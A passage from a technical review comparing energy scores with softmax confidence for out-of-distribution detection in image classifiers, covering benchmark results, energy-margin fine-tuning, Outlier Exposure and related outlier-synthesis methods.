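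Energy most clearly outperformed softmax probability on a network trained on SVHN, where it improved both FPR95 and AUROC on all six collections. The average FPR95 fell from 22.52% to 13.83%, and the AUROC rose from 96.33% to 97.18%. LSUN-Crop showed the smallest improvement in FPR95 on this network, so energy doesn't have a large advantage on that collection for every classifier.

Liu and colleagues averaged their results over ten random batches of test images but did not report the spread across training runs, so we can't tell from their results how much a second network trained in the same way would differ.

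### How FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

On Textures, the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 improved by 6.5 points while its AUROC got worse by 3.3. To see how this can happen, let FPR(t) be the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts a share t of in-distribution inputs. FPR95 is FPR(0.95), and the AUROC satisfies

$$1 - \mathrm{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{FPR}(t)\,dt$$

The right-hand side is the average false positive rate over all acceptance rates. For Textures it is 11.50% with the MSP and 14.78% with energy. With energy, the detector lets through fewer textures when it accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, but it must let through more at some stricter thresholds. Some textures must therefore have higher energy scores than many CIFAR-10 images.

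Energy may do better at the 95% threshold because some familiar images are ambiguous. Ties between classes lower the MSP, so an MSP detector needs a low threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Ties don't lower the energy score, so an energy detector can use a stricter threshold. This advantage would shrink if the detectors accepted fewer familiar images, because the MSP detector could then reject the ambiguous ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

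An operator who has already decided to accept 95% of familiar images should prefer energy for this network, even on Textures. The MSP might work better for someone willing to reject a larger share of familiar images.

### Near and far images in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison in OpenOOD v1.5, which abbreviates energy as EBO. They trained three 18-layer residual networks (ResNet-18) on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For the full ImageNet, they used one pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROCs in %, with standard deviations over the three training runs.

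| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, energy | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 91.21 ± 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 90.13 ± 0.09 | 90.86 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet | 76.02 | 75.89 | 85.23 | 89.47 |

Energy does better than softmax probability on far-OOD images for all four datasets, but worse on near-OOD images for three of them. The differences on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the variation between training runs, so that result is best treated as a tie. Energy's near-OOD deficit on ImageNet-200 is small but many times the standard deviation. Its largest gain, 4.2 points, is on far-OOD images for the full ImageNet, but that result comes from only one network, so there is no estimate of the variation between training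 runs.

The number of classes doesn't explain the pattern well, because the far-OOD gains don't rise steadily with it. They are 0.5, 2.0, 0.7 and 4.2 points for 10, 100, 200 and 1000 classes. ImageNet-200 and the full ImageNet share OOD collections, but their networks differ in depth and training, so the extra classes alone may not explain the jump from 0.7 to 4.2 points.

These results favour energy less on CIFAR-10 than the original ones did, partly because the OOD images differ. Zhang and colleagues leave out LSUN-Resize because obvious artefacts make its images trivial to detect. That exclusion alone would have changed little, since Liu and colleagues' FPR95 gain on CIFAR-10 would still have been 16.7 points. But only three of Liu and colleagues' six collections, Textures, SVHN and Places365, also appear in OpenOOD's far group. On those three, energy's average AUROC in the original CIFAR-10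 experiment was 88.7%, against 89.5% for the MSP, so the original AUROC gain came entirely from LSUN and iSUN. On CIFAR-100, energy's advantage on the same three collections was 2.4 points, close to OpenOOD's 2.0.

The definition of FPR95 also matters. In Liang, Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, energy's FPR95 was 11 points higher than the MSP's, the reverse of the original result. The comparison's two AUROCs, 89.83% and 90.00%, exactly match the CIFAR-10 results above averaged over OpenOOD's two near and four far collections. The figures therefore almost certainly come from the same networks and follow OpenOOD's convention of setting the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD images.

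Under that convention, the OOD images with the highest scores determine the threshold. If a few of them have very high energy scores, the detector must flag many familiar images to catch them. This helps explain why switching to energy reduced FPR95 by 18 points in one experiment and raised it by 11 in the other, while AUROC rose slightly in both. The networks and OOD images also differed, so the convention may not account for the whole reversal.

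### Whether the gain needs information that softmax discards

The usual argument for energy is that it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes. For OpenOOD's CIFAR networks, one can estimate how much of that level could have survived training. The networks trained for 100 epochs of 391 steps each, with a learning rate that fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve and so averaged about 0.05. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective rate by 10. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum of the class vectors shrinks by a factor of

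$$e^{-0.0005 \times 0.5 \times 39{,}100} \approx e^{-9.8} \approx 0.00006$$

If the weight decay covers the last layer, as it usually does, the mean logit is therefore practically the same for every input. The energy score then depends only on the class probabilities, so its 2-point gain on CIFAR-100 must come from using those probabilities better, not from information that softmax discards.

Zhang and colleagues' results for the MSP after temperature scaling also support this reading. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, chosen so that the classifier's confidence on familiar images matches its accuracy. Like the ordinary MSP, the resulting score doesn't depend on the level of the logits. It beat energy on near-OOD images for three datasets and matched it on CIFAR-100. On far-OOD images, it closed about half or more of the gap between the ordinary MSP and energy on every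 dataset. On the full ImageNet, for example, it scored 87.56%, compared with 85.23% for the ordinary MSP and 89.47% for energy.

The other result comes from Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They compared four training losses and didn't test energy. For networks trained with cross-entropy, they scored inputs by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when one class dominates and high when the probabilities are nearly equal. They trained five ResNet-18 networks per dataset with settings close to OpenOOD's, so their results are useful for a rough comparison (AUROC in %).

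| Training data | Entropy, near / far | Energy in OpenOOD, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.23 / 90.98 | 87.58 / 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 80.91 / 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.54 / 91.16 | 82.50 / 90.86 |

Entropy matches or beats energy in almost every comparison, although it depends only on the class probabilities. Small differences mean little, because the two columns come from different networks and Genç and colleagues chose entropy over the MSP using a validation set of OOD images. Still, a detector for these networks seems able to match energy's performance without using the overall level of the logits.

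A score can perform about as well as energy without the sum of exponentials. In OpenOOD, the maximum logit stayed within 0.6 points of energy in all eight comparisons and was ahead in five.

### Differences between ImageNet architectures

Much larger differences appear when the architecture changes. *TriScore* tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows *TriScore*'s per-collection AUROCs (in %), averaged separately for the near and far groups.

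| Network | MSP, near / far | Maximum logit, near / far | Energy, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| RegNet | 82.6 / 91.7 | 88.2 / 95.5 | 88.5 / 95.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 68.3 / 83.5 | 62.4 / 79.0 |
| Swin-T | 76.8 / 86.3 | 75.7 / 84.8 | 73.2 / 81.3 |

On RegNet, energy beats the MSP by about 6 points on near-OOD images and 4 on far-OOD images. On ViT-B/16, it is worse by 11 and 7 points, respectively. These gaps are much larger than those between the CIFAR networks, and they appear on both near- and far-OOD images, so the distance of the OOD data isn't the main factor.

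The ResNet-50 results match OpenOOD's to within rounding, which suggests that both used the same ready-made network, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests. The same is true of Xu and Yang's baseline for CIFAR-10, whose AUROCs for energy are identical to OpenOOD's. Many papers report that energy beats the MSP on far-OOD images, but together they rely on fewer networks than there are papers.

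Within one network, the results also depend on the OOD collection. On ResNet-50, energy improved AUROC most on Textures, scoring 88.70% compared with 82.43% for the MSP. But in the original CIFAR-10 experiment, energy lost the most AUROC on Textures.

*TriScore* also includes a harder kind of unfamiliar input, ImageNet photographs altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. Averaged over ten alteration methods, energy's AUROC was 5 points below the MSP's on ResNet-50 (54.60% against 59.64%) and 9 points above it on RegNet (70.29% against 61.40%). On the two transformers, the scores were within about 1 point of each other, although energy had done much worse than the MSP on ordinary OOD images.

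On ResNet-50, energy had a higher AUROC than the MSP when the attack altered the image in a single step (73.49% against 70.85%), but a lower one when the attack repeated many small steps (44.33% against 52.32%). An AUROC below 50% means that the altered photographs tended to have higher energy scores than normal ones. This is probably because repeated steps keep raising the logit of a wrong class, which also raises the energy score.

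### The same architecture with different training

Energy's poor results on ViT-B/16 don't extend to all transformers. Rakotoarivony's *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found the opposite with another ViT-B/16 classifier for ImageNet. It also tested BiT, a large convolutional network. Both papers use the OOD collections iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures, so their results are directly comparable (AUROC in %, MSP first and energy second).

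| Network | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 in *TriScore* | 88.19 → 79.30 | 85.06 → 81.17 |
| ViT-B/16 of Rakotoarivony | 96.13 → 98.66 | 87.13 → 93.42 |
| BiT of Rakotoarivony | 87.90 → 84.52 | 79.76 → 81.10 |

On iNaturalist, energy is 9 points worse than the MSP for one ViT-B/16 and 2.5 points better for the other. Across all four of Rakotoarivony's collections, switching to energy on the ViT raised the average AUROC from 88.62% to 93.28% and reduced FPR95 from 46.14% to 29.13%, a gain as large as the original one on CIFAR-10. Since the two networks have the same architecture, the difference probably comes from their training, including any pretraining before ImageNet, though neither paper tests this.

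For BiT, energy did worse than the MSP on iNaturalist but better on the other three collections, including Textures, with an average gain of 1.7 points in AUROC. A test on only one collection could therefore have favoured either score.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* tests 21 detectors on 54 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different strategies, using eight OOD datasets. Its results contradict the common assumption that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting unfamiliar images. When the training strategy changes, accuracy therefore can't replace a direct test of OOD detection.

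The training loss can matter as much as the detection score. In Genç and colleagues' comparison, far-OOD AUROCs for CIFAR-10 ranged from 90.98% with cross-entropy to 92.34% with a loss that trains the classifier to rank images correctly for each class. Both results used the entropy of the class probabilities as the detection score, so the score can't explain the difference. That difference is almost three times OpenOOD's gap between energy and the MSP on the same task.

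### Testing the role of the smaller logits

In *TriScore*'s results for RegNet and both transformers, the maximum logit falls between energy and the MSP. This would be expected if their difference came from the smaller logits, which affect energy and the MSP in opposite directions. Shijo and colleagues investigated this explanation on six ImageNet classifiers, averaging results over six OOD collections (AUROC / FPR95 in %).

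| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.70 / 77.82 | 74.76 / 80.26 | 73.90 / 86.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.64 / 74.95 | 83.17 / 66.39 | 83.61 / 64.33 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.87 / 56.76 | 79.06 / 55.93 | 75.96 / 63.7 |
| ViT | 85.85 / 45.21 | 83.21 / 39.92 | 81.38 / 40.86 |
| Swin | 83.68 / 54.19 | 83.56 / 47.94 | 82.18 / 48.67 |
| Eva | 87.98 / 40.88 | 87.58 / 36.63 | 86.92 / 34.78 |

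Energy has a lower AUROC than the MSP on five of the six networks but a better FPR95 on four. On ViT, Swin and Eva, energy has the worse AUROC but the better FPR95, as it did for the original CIFAR-10 network on Textures. The AUROC of the maximum logit is between those of the MSP and energy on every network.

Which score does better doesn't follow from a model's architecture or accuracy. ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3 are both convolutional networks with similar ImageNet accuracy (77.22% and 77.90%), but energy's AUROC is 1.8 points below the MSP's on ResNet-50d and 6.0 points above it on MobileNetV3. Of the models in the table, energy's AUROC falls furthest below the MSP's on EfficientNetV2, which is also a convolutional network.

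To test the role of the smaller logits, Shijo and colleagues sorted each image's logits by size and rescaled each rank to have the same mean and spread over the training data. They then either added the average of the 999 smaller logits to the largest one or subtracted it. Subtracting worked better for ResNet-50d, and adding worked better for MobileNetV3. This matched the results for the standard scores, with softmax probability working better for ResNet-50d and energy working better for MobileNetV3.

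They also let the sign vary by rank, choosing the signs with artificial OOD examples made by blending pairs of training images and sampling unlikely feature vectors. Detection then improved on every network. For Eva, the second- and 350th-largest logits were much the same for ImageNet and iNaturalist images, but the 190th and 900th separated the two datasets about as well as the largest logit did. The MSP and energy each apply one sign to all the smaller logits, so neither can make full use of such a pattern.

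This is good evidence that the smaller logits carry useful information whose direction varies from network to network. It is weaker evidence about energy, because the test score gives every rank the same weight. A small change in a logit affects energy in proportion to the probability of its class, so the 900th-largest logit normally has almost no effect. The experiment also doesn't explain why the right sign differs between networks. The optimiser may be the reason, since AdamW can leave a large offset shared by all the logits, while SGD with weight decay removes it. Measuring the mean logits of these networks on familiar and unfamiliar images would test this.

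### What the differences imply for the density claim

Energy's AUROC varies between OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 networks, even though they share an architecture, a training recipe and a dataset. Its standard deviation on far-OOD images is 0.92 points, about twice the MSP's. The input density p(x) depends only on the training data, so if energy scores followed it exactly, all classifiers trained on the same images would rank inputs in the same order, and their energy scores would have the same AUROC.

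The variation on ImageNet is far larger. In *TriScore*, energy's far-OOD AUROC ranges from 79.0% on ViT-B/16 to 95.7% on RegNet. Some of these networks may have been trained on other images before ImageNet, which would change the relevant density. But if two networks have the same training data and different AUROCs, the strict form of the claim can't hold for both.

The looser claim, that energy correlates with log p(x) more closely than the MSP does, is harder to test because nobody knows the true density of photographs. Even if it is true on ViT-B/16, energy could still be the worse detector there, as the exact density was in Morteza and Li's simulation.

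## Fine-tuning a classifier with energy margins

Cross-entropy training doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, which affects the energy score. Liu and colleagues therefore also proposed training the score directly. They briefly fine-tuned a trained classifier on its original training data and a large collection of unrelated photographs. These photographs, called auxiliary outliers, stand in for the OOD inputs the detector will later receive. Fine-tuning lowers the free energy of the training images and raises that of the outliers. This procedure doesn't need the density argument because the loss directly encourages the separation.

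### The objective

The full loss is cross-entropy plus λ times two penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right] \right)$$

Here x is a training image with label y, x′ is an auxiliary outlier, and each expectation is an average over the corresponding images. The cross-entropy term keeps the classifier accurate. The other two terms are penalties called squared hinges. The first is zero for a training image whose free energy is at or below the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and grows with the square of any excess. The second penalizes outliers in the same way when their free energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, training images need an energy score of at least 23 to avoid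 a penalty, and outliers need a score of at most 5.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin m, with the penalty max(0, E(x) − E(x′) + m). The gap between the two energies could be stable, but the energies themselves didn't settle. This can happen because adding the same constant to the logits of every input leaves the gap, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. Two separate margins fix the level of the energies, and Liu and colleagues found training more stable with them.

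Outlier Exposure (OE), an earlier method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, also trains on auxiliary outliers, but it pushes their class probabilities towards uniform. Its penalty on an outlier is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p(k \mid x')$$

The OE penalty depends only on the class probabilities, so, like ordinary training, it does not constrain the overall level of the logits. An outlier can minimize one penalty but not the other. With logits (5, 5, 5), an outlier has the lowest possible OE penalty, but its free energy is −6.10, which violates a margin of −5. With logits (4, −10, −10), an outlier has a free energy of −4.00 and satisfies the margin, although the classifier gives the first class a probability of almost 1.

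The outlier margin is harder to meet with more classes. If a classifier's logits average zero, its energy score can't fall below log K, where K is the number of classes. Lowering an outlier's score to 5 is therefore easy with 10 classes but requires nearly uniform predictions with 100. With 1000 classes, it is impossible unless the mean logit falls below zero.

### One training step

Suppose the CIFAR-10 image from Liu and colleagues' illustration is a training image, the SVHN image is an auxiliary outlier, and λ = 0.1.

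| | Free energy | Margin | Distance from margin | Penalty times λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | −11.19 | −23 | 11.81 | 0.1 × 11.81² = 13.9 |
| Outlier | −7.11 | −5 | 2.11 | 0.1 × 2.11² = 0.45 |

Nearly all of the loss at this point comes from the familiar training image, which contributes about 30 times as much as the outlier even though the network already classifies it well. The training image's MSP is 1.0 to the published precision, so its cross-entropy is close to zero if the predicted label is correct.

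The gradients show what the penalties do to the logits. Since the energy score responds to each logit in proportion to its class probability, the gradient of the training image's penalty with respect to logit k is

$$-2\lambda \left(E(x) - m_{\text{in}}\right) p(k \mid x)$$

Summed over the classes, the gradient for the training image is −2 × 0.1 × 11.81 = −2.36, and for the outlier it is +0.42. Unlike cross-entropy and OE, whose gradients sum to zero, the energy penalties therefore move the mean logit, raising it for training images and lowering it for outliers. This can create an offset that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

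The penalty on training images does not depend on their labels. If the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1 really shows a truck, the third class, cross-entropy lowers the cat logit at a rate of 0.84. But the photograph's free energy is −4.17, so the energy penalty raises the same logit at a rate of 3.18. Together, they raise the cat logit about twice as fast as the truck logit. This matters little if the classifier already gets nearly all its training images right, which is a reason to start from a trained classifier instead of a new one.

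### Training settings and a misprint

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell along a cosine curve. Each batch contained 128 training images and 256 outliers, and λ was 0.1. The run took about six minutes on one GPU. They chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on validation data, and suggested searching near the average energies that the original classifier gives to in-distribution and OOD inputs.

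The main text of the paper swaps the candidate values for the two margins, giving −3, −5 and −7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{in}}$ were −5 and $m_{\text{out}}$ were −23, neither image in the worked step would receive a penalty, so the loss would not separate them. The appendix gives usable values, with $m_{\text{in}}$ at −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and $m_{\text{out}}$ at −5 for both. Liu and colleagues found that the exact value of $m_{\text{out}}$ mattered little within the range they tried, but that setting $m_{\text{in}}$ too low made optimisation difficult and detection worse.

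### The first results

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Liu and colleagues removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same classifiers with OE, using the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes. All results are percentages averaged over their six OOD collections.

| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Test error |
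|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.01 | 91.88 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 8.53 | 98.30 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy margins | 3.32 | 98.92 | 4.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy, no fine-tuning | 73.60 | 79.56 | 24.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 58.10 | 85.19 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy margins | 47.55 | 88.46 | 24.58 |

Most of the improvement from fine-tuning with energy margins comes from training on outliers, which Outlier Exposure (OE) also does. OE still uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its detection score, yet it achieved about nine tenths of the reduction in FPR95 that energy margins did on CIFAR-10, and about two thirds on CIFAR-100. These reductions are relative to the MSP of the original classifier, which had an FPR95 of 51.04% on CIFAR-10.

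The advantage over OE on CIFAR-100 is also uneven. FPR95 on SVHN was 65.91% with OE and 28.97% with energy margins, and this difference accounts for more than half of the average gain. On the other five datasets, the average gain was 5.3 points. On the shrunken LSUN photographs, the fine-tuned network accepted 64.83% of the OOD images, while the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 21.23% without any outlier training.

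After fine-tuning, test error fell slightly on CIFAR-10, to 4.87% in the paper's table but 4.98% in its text, and rose by half a percentage point on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, with a fixed random seed, so these changes are too small to interpret.

A CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned this way also reached an AUROC of 94% against CIFAR-100, up from 87%. This is a hard near-OOD test, but CIFAR-100's photographs come from Tiny Images, so the outliers resembled the test images even after duplicates were removed. Tiny Images was later withdrawn, so the experiment is hard to repeat exactly. Later work often uses a subset of 300,000 images instead.

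### Outliers made from the training data

Suitable outliers are hard to find in some fields, and several researchers have tried to do without them. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) synthesises outliers from the classifier's features. Like GEM, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features. It then draws 10,000 feature vectors from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier. The virtual outlier needs no image, because the last layer can compute logits directly from features.

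VOS also replaces the two hinges with a logistic loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\phi(E(x))}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\phi(E(v))}\right)\right]$$

Here v is a virtual outlier and φ is a small neural network with one number as input and one as output. The loss pushes φ(E) down for training data and up for outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the same loss as binary cross-entropy, with the energy as input to a classifier that separates real features from virtual ones. At test time, VOS uses φ(E) instead of E as its score. Nothing forces φ to be increasing, so the detector can rank inputs differently from the energy score.

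Du and colleagues' loss removes the two margins, but users must still choose its weight in the overall objective, so it is not free of hyperparameters as the researchers claim. They compared the losses using the same virtual outliers. They trained object detectors, which find and label several objects in one photograph, on PASCAL VOC or the driving scenes of BDD100K, and took the OOD objects from COCO. FPR95 is in %, and detection accuracy is measured as mean average precision.

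| Loss on the virtual outliers | VOC, FPR95 | VOC, accuracy | BDD100K, FPR95 | BDD100K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared hinges | 49.75 | 46.5 | 54.29 | 29.5 |
| Extra class for outliers | 65.25 | 47.0 | 52.98 | 30.1 |
| Logistic | 47.53 | 48.9 | 44.27 | 31.3 |

The logistic loss is clearly better than the hinges on BDD100K. On VOC it leads by 2.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.9 over its three runs, although it preserves accuracy better. The energy in these experiments also has a learned weight for each class. Replacing those weights with constants raised the FPR95 to 51.59% on VOC and 49.25% on BDD100K, so on VOC the class weights mattered more than the choice between logistic and hinge loss.

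For a CIFAR-10 classifier, VOS reduced the FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87% without using outside data. Liu and colleagues used real outliers and reduced it from the same baseline to 3.32% on the same six datasets.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make outliers by altering the training images. They rotate them, blur them, add noise, cut out patches, shuffle pieces or keep only the edges. A rotated dog is still a dog, so these images aren't truly OOD, and Wu and colleagues describe them as lying between familiar and unfamiliar data. A first version, OEST, fine-tunes on them with the two hinges. A second, OEST\*, uses the loss

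$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{E(x^{+}) - E(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, x⁺ is an altered image and β is 10. The paper prints this loss without the minus sign, which would reverse its effect.

Wu and colleagues justify the change with the density formula. The normalising constant Z changes during training, so lowering E(x) doesn't necessarily raise the modelled density at x. Z cancels in the ratio of two densities, which depends only on the difference between their energies. This objection to the hinges is correct, but the new loss doesn't fit a density either, because it compares training images with altered ones rather than with samples from the model. Adding a constant to every energy also leaves the new loss unchanged, which restores the freedom that Liu and colleagues wanted to remove.

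Both versions improve on the plain energy score. Wu and colleagues tested networks from OpenOOD against its near and far collections. Their FPR95 values appear to follow OpenOOD's convention, so they aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. All values are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 48.24 | 90.00 | 56.26 | 80.15 |
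| VOS | 45.97 | 89.79 | 54.32 | 81.19 |
| OEST (hinges) | 15.61 | 96.22 | 49.78 | 83.32 |
| OEST\* (difference) | 15.33 | 96.30 | 39.25 | 88.03 |

VOS gains little over plain energy here and has a slightly lower AUROC on CIFAR-10. The two versions of OEST are almost equal on CIFAR-10, but OEST\* is much better on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to the sounder loss. But OEST\* also started with a learning rate ten times higher and used a different weight for its energy term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

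On CIFAR-100, neither version improved the AUROC against CIFAR-10, the nearest OOD dataset, and OEST\* lowered it from 79.05% to 75.22%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 images. With a deeper, 50-layer network, the same method raised the AUROC from 82.27% to 94.56%.

The choice of outliers can have a large effect even when the loss stays the same. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier of Japanese characters and used handwritten digits as OOD inputs. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 photographs raised the energy score's AUROC only from 89.6% to 91.4%, while altered characters raised it to 98.6% and handwritten English letters to 99.8%. The letters resemble the digits that the detector had to reject, but someone who didn't know the OOD inputs in advance could not be sure of choosing them. Among the alterations, rotation alone worked nearly as well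 as all six together for CIFAR-10, while added noise alone lowered the average AUROC from 90.00% to 88.03%.

### Unlabelled images from deployment

A deployed classifier receives unlabelled images, some familiar and some not. Treating them all as outliers would make the two energy penalties conflict, because the familiar images would have to score below 5 as outliers and above 23 as training data. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh et al., 2022) proposes a method for this setting, WOODS, which minimises the share of deployment images that the detector accepts, while requiring it to accept at least 95% of the training images and to keep the classification loss below a limit.

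If a share π of the deployment images is OOD, the detector accepts a share

$$(1 - \pi)\,\mathrm{TPR} + \pi\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

of them, where TPR and FPR are the shares of familiar and OOD images it accepts. The constraint holds the TPR at 95% or more, so the remaining way to lower the total is to lower the FPR. With π = 0.1, rejecting every OOD image reduces the total from 95.5% to 85.5%. In practice WOODS replaces the yes-or-no decisions with a smooth function of the energy, with its threshold at zero.

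Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with outliers from the 300,000-image subset of Tiny Images, mixed with familiar images in different proportions. These are the average FPR95s (in %) over five other OOD collections:

| Share of OOD images, π | OE | Energy margins | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
| 1.0 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.6 |

WOODS clearly outperforms the other two methods when most of the deployment images are familiar, but all three perform about equally well when every image is OOD. Its benefit therefore comes from handling the mixture. The similar results with clean outliers also cast some doubt on the large advantage over OE in the original experiment.

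The results were far better when the OOD images in the mixture came from the same collection as the test images. With π = 0.1, the average FPR95 was 11.53% for WOODS, 18.89% for OE and 19.72% for energy margins. A variant of WOODS that used a small separate network on the features instead of energy did best, at 7.80%. The energy score is thus not essential when the detector is trained on the same kind of OOD images it is tested on. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected it to help when the two kinds differ, because it already works to some extent before fine-tuning, and they report that it did in some experiments.

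Deployment images may also show familiar objects in poor conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs, and a detector that rejects these is too strict. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), a version of WOODS trained on a mixture that included such images classified 97.88% of clean digits correctly but only 88.10% of degraded ones. The paper adds an energy margin that moves the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, aiming to have the detector accept degraded images of known classes.

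### Outliers that favour some classes

A classifier may assign most of the auxiliary outliers to a few of its classes. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, give these outliers a stronger penalty. They first run the original classifier on the outliers and record the share P(k) that it assigns to each class. Each outlier then gets a number

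$$Z(x') = \sum_k p(k \mid x')\, P(k)$$

which is high if the classifier assigns it to a class that attracts many outliers. This Z is unrelated to the normalising constant of a density. The outlier penalty becomes

$$Z(x') \max\left(0,\; m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x') - E(x')\right)^2$$

so Z raises both the weight and the margin. The published equation has the sign inside the hinge reversed, which would push the energy of outliers down. With α = 10 and a margin of −5, an outlier confidently assigned to a class that attracts 40% of the outliers has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.4. If the class attracts only 2%, the margin is −4.8 and the weight 0.02. In the experiments, an exponent on P(k) controls how strongly the classes differ.

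The gains are larger when the training classes differ greatly in size. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, the average FPR95 over six runs fell from 33.79% to 30.60%, and accuracy rose from 74.53% to 76.22%. On the ordinary datasets, FPR95 fell only from 14.82% to 14.51% for CIFAR-10 and from 43.02% to 42.93% for CIFAR-100.

Choi and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on the unequal CIFAR-10. The weight alone reduced the FPR95 to 31.00%, and the margin alone reduced it to 32.44%. When they instead gave the stronger penalty to outliers from rarely chosen classes, the FPR95 rose to 39.82%. This is good evidence that the class balance of the outliers matters, and that the improvement doesn't come merely from changing the overall size of the penalty.

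### A test on plant disease

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* applies several of these methods to a smaller and less standard problem, sorting photographs of apple leaves into five classes (four diseases and healthy). The outliers were 1,600 ImageNet-O photographs from classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand. Margins from CIFAR-10 wouldn't suit a different network, so the margins for leaves and outliers were set at the median energy that the original classifier gave to validation images of each. Half of the leaves therefore met their margin before fine-tuning began.

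The table gives AUROCs and classification accuracy averaged over the classes (in %).

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 93.4 |
| OE | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| WOODS | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 91.6 |
| Energy margins | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

Energy margins beat OE on all three collections, with the largest gap on flowers. But a classifier with a sixth class for outliers did better still, and was also more accurate. The study treats this as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison, on the grounds that labelled outliers are rarely available. Yet OE and energy margins used the same 1,600 photographs and also needed labels showing which images were outliers. The six-class network's lead may not come from the sixth class alone, because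 it also started again from ImageNet weights and used a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. In Du and colleagues' experiments with synthetic outliers, an extra class did worse than the logistic energy loss.

Training was fragile, and the energy gap between leaves and outliers never formed when the learning rate was too high. WOODS was harder to stabilise because it increases the weight of a constraint whenever the network violates it. In early runs, one weight grew beyond 20, accuracy fell by 20%, and the free energy of familiar leaves rose from −8 towards 0. Capping the weight, slowing the update and loosening the constraint solved the problem.

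The study also measured the distance from each image's features to those of its five nearest training images. For separating leaves from flowers, this distance had an AUROC of 81% before energy fine-tuning and 98% afterwards. The fine-tuned network's energy score, which the training had targeted, had an AUROC of 95%. Fine-tuning therefore changed the features as well as the logits.

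## What margin fine-tuning estimates, and how it fares under matched training

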